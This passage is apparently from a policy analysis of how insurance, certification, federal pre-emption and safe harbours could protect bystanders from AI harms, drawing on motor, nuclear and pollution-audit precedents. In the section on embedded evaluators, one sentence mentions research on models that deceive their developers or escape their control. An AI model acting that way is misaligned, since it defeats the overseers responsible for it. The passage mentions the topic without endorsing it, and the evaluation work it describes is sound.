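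Some evidence suggests that monitoring works. In a study that Trout cites, American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. They were safer than average to begin with, so the same offer might do less for reckless drivers. Another study he cites, by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, is more relevant to strangers because it concerns underground fuel tanks, which can contaminate neighbours' water when they leak. After one state closed a public fund that had paid for clean-ups, and owners turned to private insurance priced by risk, leaks fell by more than 20%. The Texas oil rule also reduced environmental damage, partly by driving out small producers.

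AI insurers have much less information to work with. An insurer entering a new market usually sells small policies, waits for claims and adjusts its prices. Trout and colleagues argue that AI changes too quickly for this, and that insurers should test the systems themselves and base premiums on the results. For now, many insurers may not know how careful their policyholders are. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risks adequately. In another, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but the gap suggests that insurers aren't monitoring their policyholders closely.

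### When lawyers are cheaper than safety

An insurer wants to reduce its payouts, and it can do that without preventing any accidents. Suppose the insurer of a careless firm expects to pay 15. A precaution that costs 3 would lower this to 10. Lawyers who defeat half the claims would also cost 3, but would lower it to 7.5.

| What the insurer pays for | Expected claims | Spending | Total | Chance of an accident |
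|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15% |
| The precaution | 10 | 3 | 13 | 10% |
| Lawyers | 7.5 | 3 | 10.5 | 15% |
| Both | 5 | 6 | 11 | 10% |

The insurer does best by hiring the lawyers and leaving the firm as dangerous as before, because once the lawyers defeat half the claims, the precaution saves only 2.5, which is less than it costs.

In research on hacking insurance that Trout cites, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers hire lawyers who hide damaging information about what went wrong, which reduces the firm's liability but makes further harm more likely. Communications with a lawyer are often confidential in court, so a firm has a reason to run its investigation through one and put little in writing. The engineers who could prevent the next break-in may then learn less from the last one. Shauhin Talesh found something similar in insurance against discrimination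 claims, where insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid lawsuits. An employer that uses hiring software could get the same coaching, which would not help rejected applicants.

Trout calls this the most severe way that regulation by insurance can fail, and recommends clearer and stricter liability as a remedy. If victims don't have to prove carelessness, lawyers have less to dispute, but they could still contest what caused the harm, which is often the hardest thing to prove in an AI case.

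### What AI insurance covers now

Most AI insurance comes from older policies that don't exclude AI. According to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was in policies that covered the risk without mentioning it, which insurers call silent cover. The price of silent cover doesn't depend on how carefully a firm uses AI, so it works much like the flat premium in the example.

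Silent cover can still help a bystander, because American courts tend to interpret unclear policies in the policyholder's favour. But the insurer may contest the claim first. A think-tank has warned insurance brokers about such disputes (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

Insurers have begun to remove this cover. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, published clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. If a firm's policy had that clause and its AI sales agent defamed a rival, the rival could probably collect only from the firm itself.

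Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, searched state records for these exclusions. By the end of July 2026 it had found 4,078 filings, 2,369 of them in force, according to Rosanes (2026) in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. A filing allows an insurer to use a clause but doesn't show how many customers have it in their policies. A lawyer whom Jergler interviewed expects that number to become clear only as policies come up for renewal. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that the exclusions were still spreading in November.

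The wording could affect people who have never heard of the AI system involved. Rosanes describes a contractor who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise ordinary job. If the estimate were wrong and a balcony fell on a passer-by, the insurer could refuse to pay under the broadest clause, and the passer-by could recover only from the contractor's own assets. One likely dispute is how much AI has to contribute before harm "arises" from it, as the title of Lyons's *Arising Out of AI?* (2026) suggests.

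A few specialist insurers now sell policies written for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. A $50 million policy would have paid Tesla's share of the compensation in Benavides, but not the punitive damages. Trout and colleagues describe these policies as expensive, often narrow and in short supply. They also advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure in the underlying model, because three developers supply over 80% of the business market and one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. If a start-up with few assets bought a policy with this exclusion, and a fault in the model it rented caused harm, the victims would have to recover their losses from the developer.

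#### How large developers insure themselves

The largest technology companies often insure themselves through a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. Trout expects Google and Microsoft to use theirs if the law requires AI insurance but allows captives. A captive can set money aside for victims, but it is a poor check on its owner because it has little independence and no competing customers to consider.

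Developers also buy ordinary insurance policies, which brokers told Trout should cover most of the smaller claims so far. These policies almost always exclude war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout for each incident. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits by September 2026, and $300 million divided equally among them would be less than $6 million each.

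#### How much of the money reaches bystanders

Nobody seems to have published figures on how AI insurance payments are split between buyers and the people they harm. American insurers don't yet have to report AI cover separately, and Trout and colleagues want regulators to require it.

The third-party claims in any breakdown could also include claims by customers, because insurers use "third party" for anyone with a claim against the policyholder. If a company's chatbot gives a client bad advice and the client sues, that is a third-party claim. Specialist AI policies can also cover the policyholder's own losses, such as damage to its data or reputation.

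Customers and outsiders may have to share the same policy limit. Suppose a firm has $50 million of cover and few other assets, and a fault in its AI agent costs its customers $45 million and outsiders $20million. If the customers settle first, only $5 million of cover is left for the outsiders. Customers know whom to sue and have contracts to rely on, so they will often be first. In many professional policies, the cost of defending the lawsuits also comes out of the limit.

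Late claims are a further problem. Some policies cover any incident that happens while they are in force, but others cover only claims made during that period. Under the second kind, a job applicant who discovers three years later that software misjudged her might find that the vendor's policy has ended.

### Compulsory insurance for the benefit of strangers

#### Motor insurance

Motor insurance is the most familiar example of insurance that people must buy largely to protect strangers. British drivers need unlimited cover for injuries to other people, while many American states require only about $25,000 per injured person. At the time of the Benavides crash, Florida did not require most drivers to have any insurance for injuries to others.

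Some drivers go without insurance even where the law requires it. The Insurance Research Council estimated that about one in seven American drivers had none in 2023. Britain has a fund, paid for by motor insurers, that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. A similar fund could help victims of AI-assisted crime when nobody can find the criminal. But Trout warns that a fund financed by a fixed levy gives the firms that pay it no reason to be careful, and so needs strict regulation alongside it.

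Compulsory motor insurance pays many victims who would otherwise get little, but there is no good evidence that it made roads safer. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) compared American states between 1970 and 1998, when many of them made insurance compulsory. They found that insuring a larger share of drivers led to more road deaths. Shavell's theory predicts this result when premiums depend only weakly on how people drive.

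Evidence from American states with no-fault systems, in which drivers claim for their injuries from their own insurers, whoever caused the crash, is less discouraging. Trout notes that research comparing these states with the rest has found no conclusive evidence that they have more accidents. But no-fault laws also change who can sue whom, so this is only indirect evidence about compulsory insurance. Moral hazard could also be worse for AI developers than for drivers, who still risk their own lives in a crash.

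#### Britain's rule for self-driving cars

Britain adapted motor insurance for cars without human drivers in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car that the government recognises as self-driving causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the people injured. Those people don't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer.

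The 2018 Act moves the hardest part of the case from the victim to an insurer that handles many similar crashes and can afford experts. It would not have covered the crash in Benavides, because Autopilot needs an attentive driver and so would not count as self-driving. In Britain, the families could instead have claimed all their compensation from McGee's ordinary motor insurer.

The Act also protects bystanders better than customers in one respect. If an owner doesn't install a software update that he knows is critical to safety, and this causes a crash, his policy can exclude his own injuries. The insurer still has to pay an injured pedestrian, though it may be able to recover the money from the owner. American AI exclusions contain no such protection for outsiders.

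Insurance can give buyers a reason to prefer cars that are safer for pedestrians. In the earlier example, a firm that took no care charged 10, one that took moderate care charged 13, and customers who ignored the danger to strangers bought the cheaper product. Suppose each buyer must also insure against harm to strangers, at a premium of 15 for the first firm's product and 10 for the second's. The totals become 25 and 23, so buyers choose the more careful firm. This works only if insurers know which models are safer, which they can learn from claims, as they are beginning to do with driverless fleets.

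A similar rule would be harder to apply to AI agents, because the victim of an agent may not know who was running it, whereas a car has a number plate, a registered owner and a policy the police can check. The British Act also covers only death, injury and property damage, so the same rule for agents would not help a business that an agent had defamed.

#### The American nuclear pool

Private insurers would not sell the first American nuclear power stations enough coverage, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the current system, each site has $500 million of insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of private insurers. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The two layers total roughly $16 billion, which caps the industry's liability. If an accident caused $160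 billion of harm, victims would recover about a tenth of their losses unless Congress approved more.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the pool spent about $71 million on compensation and legal costs, including early payments to families who had left their homes. The pool also inspects plants and bases premiums on risk, as insurers should under Shavell's theory. But a federal regulator closely supervises the same plants, so it is hard to say how much the insurers have contributed to the plants' safety record.

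The second layer closely resembles Friedman's plan for AI developers, which relies on them to watch one another. Trout points out that reactor operators became liable for each other's accidents in 1975 but did not create an effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They had to pay only after an accident, which may have made the risk easy to ignore. Evidence from one industry over four years is not conclusive, but it suggests that AI developers should pay something in advance.

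### Trout's plan for the largest AI developers

Trout proposes compulsory insurance for the few companies that build the most advanced models. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is in the AI insurance business and so has an interest in the idea, but it did not fund the research.

Insurance has the most room to reduce harm, in Trout's analysis, when the danger is a rare catastrophe that would hurt people other than customers. Besides the lack of market pressure, managers tend to underestimate such accidents, and safety research by one developer partly benefits its rivals. Whether insurers would correct these problems depends on several conditions:

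- **Few policyholders and large policies.** Insurers told Trout that policies above about $100 million receive far more attention than small ones.
- **A specialist insurer.** It should ideally be a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders.
- **Little competition between insurers.** An insurer that pays for safety research then keeps more of the benefit.
- **Clear and preferably strict liability.** This makes preventing harm more attractive than fighting claims.

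A law that required many firms to buy about $100 million of general AI cover would meet few of these conditions. Insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the largest developers would buy the cover from captives, which are insurers they own. Trout would instead require each leading developer to have perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes, and would ban both captives and the usual exclusions.

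The market would not supply this cover by itself. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of it at 6–10% of the limit each year, or $18–30 million for a $300 million policy. Trout expects them to stop offering it above about $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers create a pool like the nuclear one if the developers didn't.

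The plan would matter mainly because developers would pay for the risk every year, before any disaster, and an outsider with money at stake would examine their precautions. The extra money for victims would matter less. Two billion dollars is less than 2% of what Hurricane Katrina cost, and Trout estimates that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, which the largest developers could pay themselves.

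That benefit depends on whether the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Trout accepts that this will be difficult, since most of the people who understand the technology work for the developers. If premiums depended mainly on a developer's size, they might slow the developer down without making it more careful. A mutual insurer could borrow engineers from its members, but its members would also be the companies it was supposed to discipline. Under a negligence rule, those members would share an interest in keeping industry standards low, because courts often judge a firm by what its competitors do. The plan therefore depends on strict liability, which Trout prefers.

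Trout does not expect insurance to prevent deliberate crimes, or to do much about harm that is diffuse or untraceable. Insurance would therefore do little for people deceived by fraudsters using AI, or for applicants quietly rejected by software.

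## What certificates test, and when they block lawsuits

Certification can protect some of the people whom lawsuits and insurance leave out, because it can work before anyone gets hurt. A tester who runs a thousand invented CVs through hiring software may find that it marks down older applicants before any real applicant misses out on a job. Whether certification protects anyone depends on who does the testing, who pays for it, whose safety it measures and what happens to the firm if it fails.

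American carmakers certify that their own models meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, can test the cars later and order a recall. In the European Union, a government authority has to approve a model before anyone can sell it. Companies that run driverless cabs in California need permits, which officials can suspend. Private bodies also award ratings and seals that no law requires.

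| Arrangement | Who tests | Who pays | Whose safety it measures | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification (American cars) | The maker, with later checks by the regulator | The maker, and taxpayers for the checks | Mostly people in the car | A recall or fine, if the regulator finds out |
| Approval before sale (European cars) | A laboratory that the government accepts | The maker | People in the car and pedestrians | All sales of the model |
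| Operating permit (driverless cabs) | Mostly the company, which reports to officials | The company | Riders and other road users | The business, until officials restore the permit |
| Private seal (crash ratings, management standards) | A private body | Insurers, or the firm itself | Whatever the body chooses | Perhaps some sales |

A strict procedure is of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. Volkswagen's diesels got through both the American and the European systems. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed adapting its brake standard to cars without pedals, which would still have to stop within the usual distance. But a driverless car could meet this standard and still fail to brake for a child, because the standard does not cover whether the software brakes when it should. The agency called that "an independent question", according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026),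 a law firm's survey.

### How car standards treat pedestrians

In 1905 a 19-year-old driver without a licence killed Branch Lewis, a nine-year-old boy, on a street in Atlanta. His mother sued the car's owner, arguing that the law should treat cars like dynamite or ferocious animals, whose owners are liable even if they were careful, but she lost. *Dangerous Instrumentality* (Jain, 2004) traces how rulings like this one established the car as an ordinary object, harmful only in the hands of a careless driver. Safety officials then concentrated on educating drivers and designing roads. In the 1950s and 1960s, courts took the same view in cases about children who had run into the sharp edges of parked cars.

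After *Elmore*, bystanders can sometimes hold a manufacturer responsible when a car malfunctions and veers across the road. Jain's conclusion that they cannot hold manufacturers responsible for dangerous designs is too strong for such cases. It is closer to the truth when the danger comes from the shape of a bonnet or bumper, which works as its designer intended.

Europe dealt with those shapes through testing. Euro NCAP, a rating body backed by governments, motoring clubs and insurers, has tested how cars injure pedestrians since 1997. EU law has required new models to pass a pedestrian test since 2005. Since 2009, a bad pedestrian score has also lowered a car's overall Euro NCAP star rating. The combined rating helps protect outsiders because a buyer who wants five stars for her own family's safety also rewards the carmaker for protecting pedestrians.

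The American ratings, which began in 1978, mostly covered the safety of people inside the car. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) reports that annual deaths among people in passenger vehicles fell from 32,043 to 26,325 between 2001 and 2021, while pedestrian deaths rose from 4,901 to 7,388. NHTSA credits its ratings with part of the fall. The ratings' neglect of pedestrians probably doesn't explain all of the rise, since road design, speed and distracted drivers also matter. NHTSA's *Pedestrian Safety* reports 7,080 pedestrian deaths in 2024.

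#### The new American test

NHTSA released its first pedestrian ratings on 18 September 2026, and 102 models from 10 manufacturers passed. It had planned the ratings for the previous model year but postponed them after carmakers complained that it had not published the test procedures, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Government Will Delay New Car Safety Rules*.

Most of the test's methods come from Euro NCAP. It simulates a car hitting a pedestrian from the side at 25 mph. Technicians launch artificial heads and legs at marked points on the front of the car and measure the forces. A car can earn 18 points for the head, 9 for the upper leg and 9 for the lower leg, and it needs 21.6 of the 36 points in total to pass. So a car with full marks for the legs could pass with only 3.6 of the 18 points for the head, where injuries are more likely to kill.

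Carmakers test their own models and send NHTSA the results, which can come from computer simulations if physical tests support them. NHTSA then buys some of the models and checks them. It tests ten head-impact points, uses any difference to correct the carmaker's other head results, and replaces the carmaker's leg results with its own. These checks should discourage cheating, but a carmaker can decline to take part. The model's page will then show that the company submitted no results, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*.

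The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the results would help consumers make informed choices. But consumers who care mainly about their own safety can ignore them, because they appear in a separate box and do not affect the star rating. Congress told NHTSA in 2021 to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists in the overall rating. NHTSA says it will eventually replace the pass-or-fail result with a comparative rating.

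#### Rules that would bind carmakers

In September 2024 NHTSA proposed a mandatory standard to limit how severely the front of a vehicle can injure a pedestrian's head. The proposal is based on an international regulation (Federal Register, 2024). WBUR (2024) called it the agency's first proposed rule on the safety of people outside a vehicle, although NHTSA had already issued a rule that year requiring cars to brake automatically for pedestrians. The head-protection standard would matter most for pickups and large SUVs, which did not meet the international standards, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The federal rule tracker FR Tracker (2024) lists two notices from 2024 for the proposal and no final rule.

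NHTSA estimated that the standard would save 67 lives a year, less than 1% of pedestrian deaths. It would make bonnets softer but not lower. Justin Tyndall, an economist at the University of Hawaii, estimated in 2024 that an extra 10 centimetres of height at the front of a vehicle raises a struck pedestrian's risk of death by 22%, and that limiting the height to 1.25 metres would save about 509 lives a year. Buyers like tall vehicles, so a height limit would create a much more direct conflict between their preferences and pedestrians' safety than a softer bonnet does.

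On 24 November 2026 NHTSA also proposed delaying the braking rule, giving the major carmakers until September 2031 to comply, two years longer than before. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, current systems perform poorly at high speed and in poor light. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and found it odd that the government was meanwhile speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

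The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a private body funded by insurers, has moved faster. It tested how well delivery vans and work pickups avoid pedestrians, and many did badly. IIHS (2026) points out that two electric vans earned the top rating, which suggests that the others could do better. Insurers pay when a policyholder's van hits somebody, so they have a reason to fund tests that a van's buyer might not care about.

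#### Whether better scores mean fewer injuries

The best evidence comes from crashes in Europe. Claus Pastor of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute compared cars' Euro NCAP pedestrian scores with police records of pedestrians they had hit. A pedestrian hit by a car with 22 points out of 36 had an estimated 0.37% chance of dying, compared with 0.58% for a car with 5 points. The estimated chance of a serious injury was 22.9%, compared with 27.4%. A Swedish study led by Johan Strandroth found that cars with medium scores caused fewer lasting injuries than cars with low scores, especially among the more severe injuries.

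These studies suggest that the test predicts injuries to outsiders, which most AI certificates can't do. The studies don't prove that publishing the scores saved the lives, because EU law was tightening at the same time and higher-scoring cars may differ in other ways, such as having better brakes.

### When the tested firm chooses the tester

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many of its more polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. The factories traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in a two-year experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

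They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers changed several things together:

1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements, without telling the auditors which ones.
4. In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings were accurate.

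Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but according to independent measurements, 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, so auditors seem to have invented the numbers their clients needed. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't.

The factories then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The people who breathe a factory's smoke are bystanders, so this is some of the strongest evidence that honest certification can protect them. The result also depended on a regulator that could close a factory or cut off its electricity. Because the researchers made all these changes at once, the experiment can't show whether the random assignment, the central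 fund or the checks mattered most.

Competition can make testers more lenient. Victor Manuel Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State for *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). The state limited what garages could charge, so they had little room to compete on price. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and they were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Drivers want their cars to pass and garages want repeat business, but the people who breathe the fumes have no part in the transaction.

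That study did not assign competitors at random, so garages in crowded areas may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The explanation is still convincing, because it doesn't require anyone to offer a bribe. Competition normally gives customers more of what they want, and people who pay for an inspection often want a certificate.

### Whether victims can sue a certifier

If certifiers had to pay for their mistakes, they might resist their clients' wishes. The largest test of this idea was the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Roughly 300,000 women worldwide received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system, which let PIP sell the implants throughout Europe. TÜV's inspectors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. They announced every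 visit and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested.

PIP collapsed in 2010, and its insurance covered only women who had their operations in France. Many victims sued TÜV instead. In the case of a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, but had to act if they saw evidence that a product might break the rules. The court let each country decide when patients could claim damages.

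Schmitt lost in Germany a few months later. But in 2020, Germany's highest civil court accepted in another patient's case that a careless certifier can owe patients compensation. French courts also disagreed before a Paris appeal court held TÜV liable in 2021, 11 years after the fraud was discovered. By then, the EU had changed its rules to require surprise inspections of medical-device makers, which probably protects future patients better than the prospect of such a slow lawsuit.

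The women had no contract with TÜV, but they were the users the certificate was supposed to protect. A bystander would have a weaker case. In 1969 a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* because the shoes carried its seal. She had relied on the seal when she bought them, whereas a pedestrian hit by a car has not relied on the car's certificate. American law sometimes holds people liable to outsiders for careless safety checks, but the outsiders usually have to show that the check made the danger worse, that the checker had taken on someone else's duty to them, or that the check led somebody to drop other precautions.

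### AI certificates in 2026

#### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act gives outsiders more attention than most product rules do. Developers of "high-risk" AI, which includes hiring software, will have to assess the dangers it poses to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whether or not those people use it. Employers will have to tell applicants when they use such hiring software. An applicant harmed by a decision based on it can ask for an explanation of the software's role, and anyone can complain to a regulator about a breach of the Act.

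But developers of hiring software will certify themselves. The Act requires an outside assessor mainly for certain biometric systems and for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need one. It also requires some organisations to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. This duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance, but not ordinary private employers.

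Applicants will also have to wait for the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

#### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City already requires a certificate based on how an AI tool treats people who are not its customers. Since July 2023, employers there may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, and the employer must publish a summary.

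The audits required by the law measure effects on the right people, but employers can keep using a tool that does badly as long as they publish the result. Employers also choose and pay the auditor, and they decide whether the law covers their software. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit. Some of the rest may not have used a tool that the law covers, but an outsider can't tell. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

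A published audit could still give a victim the statistics needed for a discrimination claim. An employer with bad results therefore has a reason to publish nothing and risk the fine, which starts at no more than $500.

#### Private standards

The best-known private standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, issued in 2023. To get certified, a company hires an auditor to check how it manages AI. The company must consider how its systems could affect individuals and society, but the standard doesn't limit how much harm they may do. TÜV's approval of PIP's quality system had a similar weakness, because a company can have excellent procedures on paper and still make a dangerous product.

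Trout and colleagues want more specific standards for AI agents, written by a body like Underwriters Laboratories, and a system for accrediting the auditors who apply them. Insurers would consider the audits when they sell policies, and might refuse to cover firms without one. This could correct some of the bias that the Gujarat experiment exposed, because an insurer loses money if a dangerous firm gets a good report. But the insurer has this incentive only for harms its policy covers. If a policy excludes defamation, the insurer has no financial reason to check whether an agent defames strangers.

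Trout and colleagues also suggest that governments recognise effective private standards in their guidance and purchasing rules. That would make a certificate more valuable, so companies would be more tempted to look for a lenient auditor.

#### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The largest developers now give outsiders internal access to examine their models. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had received access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These organisations also publish independently, within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for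 delays.

An evaluator who works among the engineers is a big improvement on an auditor who sees only what the client chooses to show, because the evaluator may learn about a failed test that the company would never have put in a public report. These organisations are also known for studying dangers that would mostly hurt people who aren't customers, such as models that deceive their developers or escape their control. They are less likely to discover that a model misjudges job applicants.

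Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners that American regulators station inside large banks. But a bank can't choose its examiners, and they report to an authority that can order changes or shut the bank down. AI developers chose their evaluators and agreed the terms with them, and no American law makes a model's release depend on the evaluators' findings. A damning report could still embarrass a developer, alert a regulator or give a victim's lawyer evidence that the developer should have known of a danger.

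### How federal approval can end a lawsuit

A certificate that doesn't protect a bystander normally leaves her no worse off, because she can still sue. She is worse off if the certificate also blocks her claim. In the United States, this can happen through pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. Most injury claims arise under state law, so pre-emption can end a lawsuit before a jury hears it.

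In 1992 Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree. She sued Honda because the car had no driver's airbag. Federal rules let carmakers choose between airbags and other devices, such as automatic seat belts. Under the law that authorized those rules, complying with a standard did not exempt anyone from liability. The Supreme Court nevertheless rejected her claim by five votes to four in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). It held that the regulator had deliberately sought a mix of devices, and that a jury verdict requiring airbags would have frustrated that plan.

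The federal medical-device law expressly forbids states to impose safety "requirements" that differ from the federal ones. Charles Riegel's doctor was treating a blocked artery when a Medtronic balloon catheter burst inside him. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that the duties juries enforce count as requirements, so Riegel's widow could not pursue the claims. The catheter had gone through the strictest form of government approval, which took officials an average of 1,200 hours per device. In a 1996 case, the Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker that had gone through a much lighter review, which averaged 20 hours.

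Diana Levine, a musician, lost her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. She sued the manufacturer, Wyeth, which pointed out that the government had approved the drug's label. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld her award of about $6.7 million because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission. The law on medicines also had no clause like the one that blocked the Riegels' lawsuit.

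A regulator's considered decision may therefore block lawsuits, while weak or absent regulation tends not to. This makes some sense if officials have weighed the same danger as the jury would. But a pedestrian could lose her claim because of a compromise that officials made mainly for drivers. NHTSA is now collecting evidence on how often automatic brakes activate for no reason. If it deliberately chose a less sensitive system to spare drivers sudden stops, a carmaker might cite *Geier* against a pedestrian who argued that the brakes should have reacted. She could respond with *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), in which the Supreme Court allowed a claim over a type of seat belt that federal rules permitted, because giving carmakers that choice was not an important aim of the rules.

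#### What Congress is considering

Covington reports that a House committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act in May 2026. The bill would create federal safety rules for driverless trucks and let a federal agency override some state regulations. After *Riegel*, the effect of such a law on lawsuits could depend heavily on whether it displaces state "regulations" or state "requirements", and on whether it expressly protects the right to sue.

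In March 2026 the White House recommended a broader measure, a national AI law that would displace state laws it considers too burdensome. It would also stop states from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. If courts treated an award of damages as such a penalty, the law could defeat claims by the families in Tumbler Ridge and by victims of other attackers who used a chatbot. Congress could prevent this by writing an explicit exception for injury claims. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would instead treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them.

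### Safe harbours

A state can also limit its own injury law by offering a safe harbour, as California's SB 813 would have done. Under the bill's 2025 version, state-authorised private organisations would have certified AI developers, and the protection would have covered claims for injury or property damage. Developers would have chosen which organisation to apply to, so the organisations, like New York's garages, could have ended up competing for clients.

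Other bills ask for less than an audit:

- **The RISE Act**, a 2025 federal bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers whose AI gives bad advice to a professional such as a doctor, if they publish certain information about the system. An injured patient could still sue the doctor but not the developer.
- **Illinois's SB 3444**, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported, would protect developers of advanced models after disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do $1 billion of damage. The developer would have to publish safety reports, and would lose the protection if it had caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

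Ohio has had a safe harbour for data breaches since 2018. A business that follows a recognised security standard has a defence if people sue it for failing to protect their information. The defence applies even if those people never chose to deal with the business.

#### The case for the trade

Negligence law requires a company to act reasonably, but a jury may not decide what that meant until years later. A standard specifies what the company must do in advance. It can also require safety work before anyone gets hurt, even from a small firm that has too little money to fear a lawsuit. ARI adds that a company with immunity can be more open about its practices because it has less reason to worry that a plaintiff will use its records. This openness could be quite valuable if Ramakrishnan is right that liability discourages developers from looking for danger.

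The trade also gives firms a reason to volunteer. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for driverless cars, partly because industry comments suggested that few companies would join. Covington notes that safety advocates also disliked it, because a voluntary programme would not have covered every company.

#### What strangers give up

In this bargain, the developer gets immunity and the public may get safer products, but a stranger who loses a legal claim has not agreed to these terms and may not know that the standard exists.

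Shavell's care example, in which spending 3 on moderate care cuts the chance of doing 100 of harm from 15% to 10%, shows what could happen to strangers. Suppose that the firm is strictly liable, but that it expects to pay only 50 per accident because many victims can't prove their claims. Leaving aside legal costs and the price of the audit, these are the expected results:

| Arrangement | Care | Cost to the firm | Strangers' loss after compensation | Total cost |
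|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits only | None | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Full immunity for moderate care | Moderate | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Full immunity under a standard that ignores strangers | None | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Compulsory moderate care, with lawsuits | Moderate | 8 | 5 | 13 |

Giving the firm full immunity in return for moderate care prevents a third of the accidents but leaves strangers worse off, because those who still get hurt receive nothing. The firm gains 4.5 and strangers lose 2.5. If the standard covers only customers' safety, strangers lose their compensation and get no extra safety.

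Strangers do best when the law makes the standard compulsory and also lets them sue. If the standard is voluntary, the firm would refuse it on those terms, because it would pay 8 instead of 7.5. But a much smaller concession would persuade it. Suppose certification reduced what the firm expects to pay per accident from 50 to 40. The firm's cost would fall to 7 and strangers' loss to 6. In this example, both sides gain as long as the firm still expects to pay between 25 and 45 per accident. A legislature could aim for that range by protecting certified firms only from punitive damages, or by making courts presume that certified firms were careful unless the victim proves otherwise.

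The example favours the trade because it assumes lawsuits are too weak to make the firm take care. If the firm expected to pay 80 per accident, it would take moderate care anyway, and strangers would bear a loss of only 2. Immunity would raise that loss to 10 without preventing any accidents. A standard can also go out of date while the immunity continues, which is a particular danger in AI. Ordinary negligence law adapts more easily, since a court can find a company careless for following an old standard once a better precaution is available.

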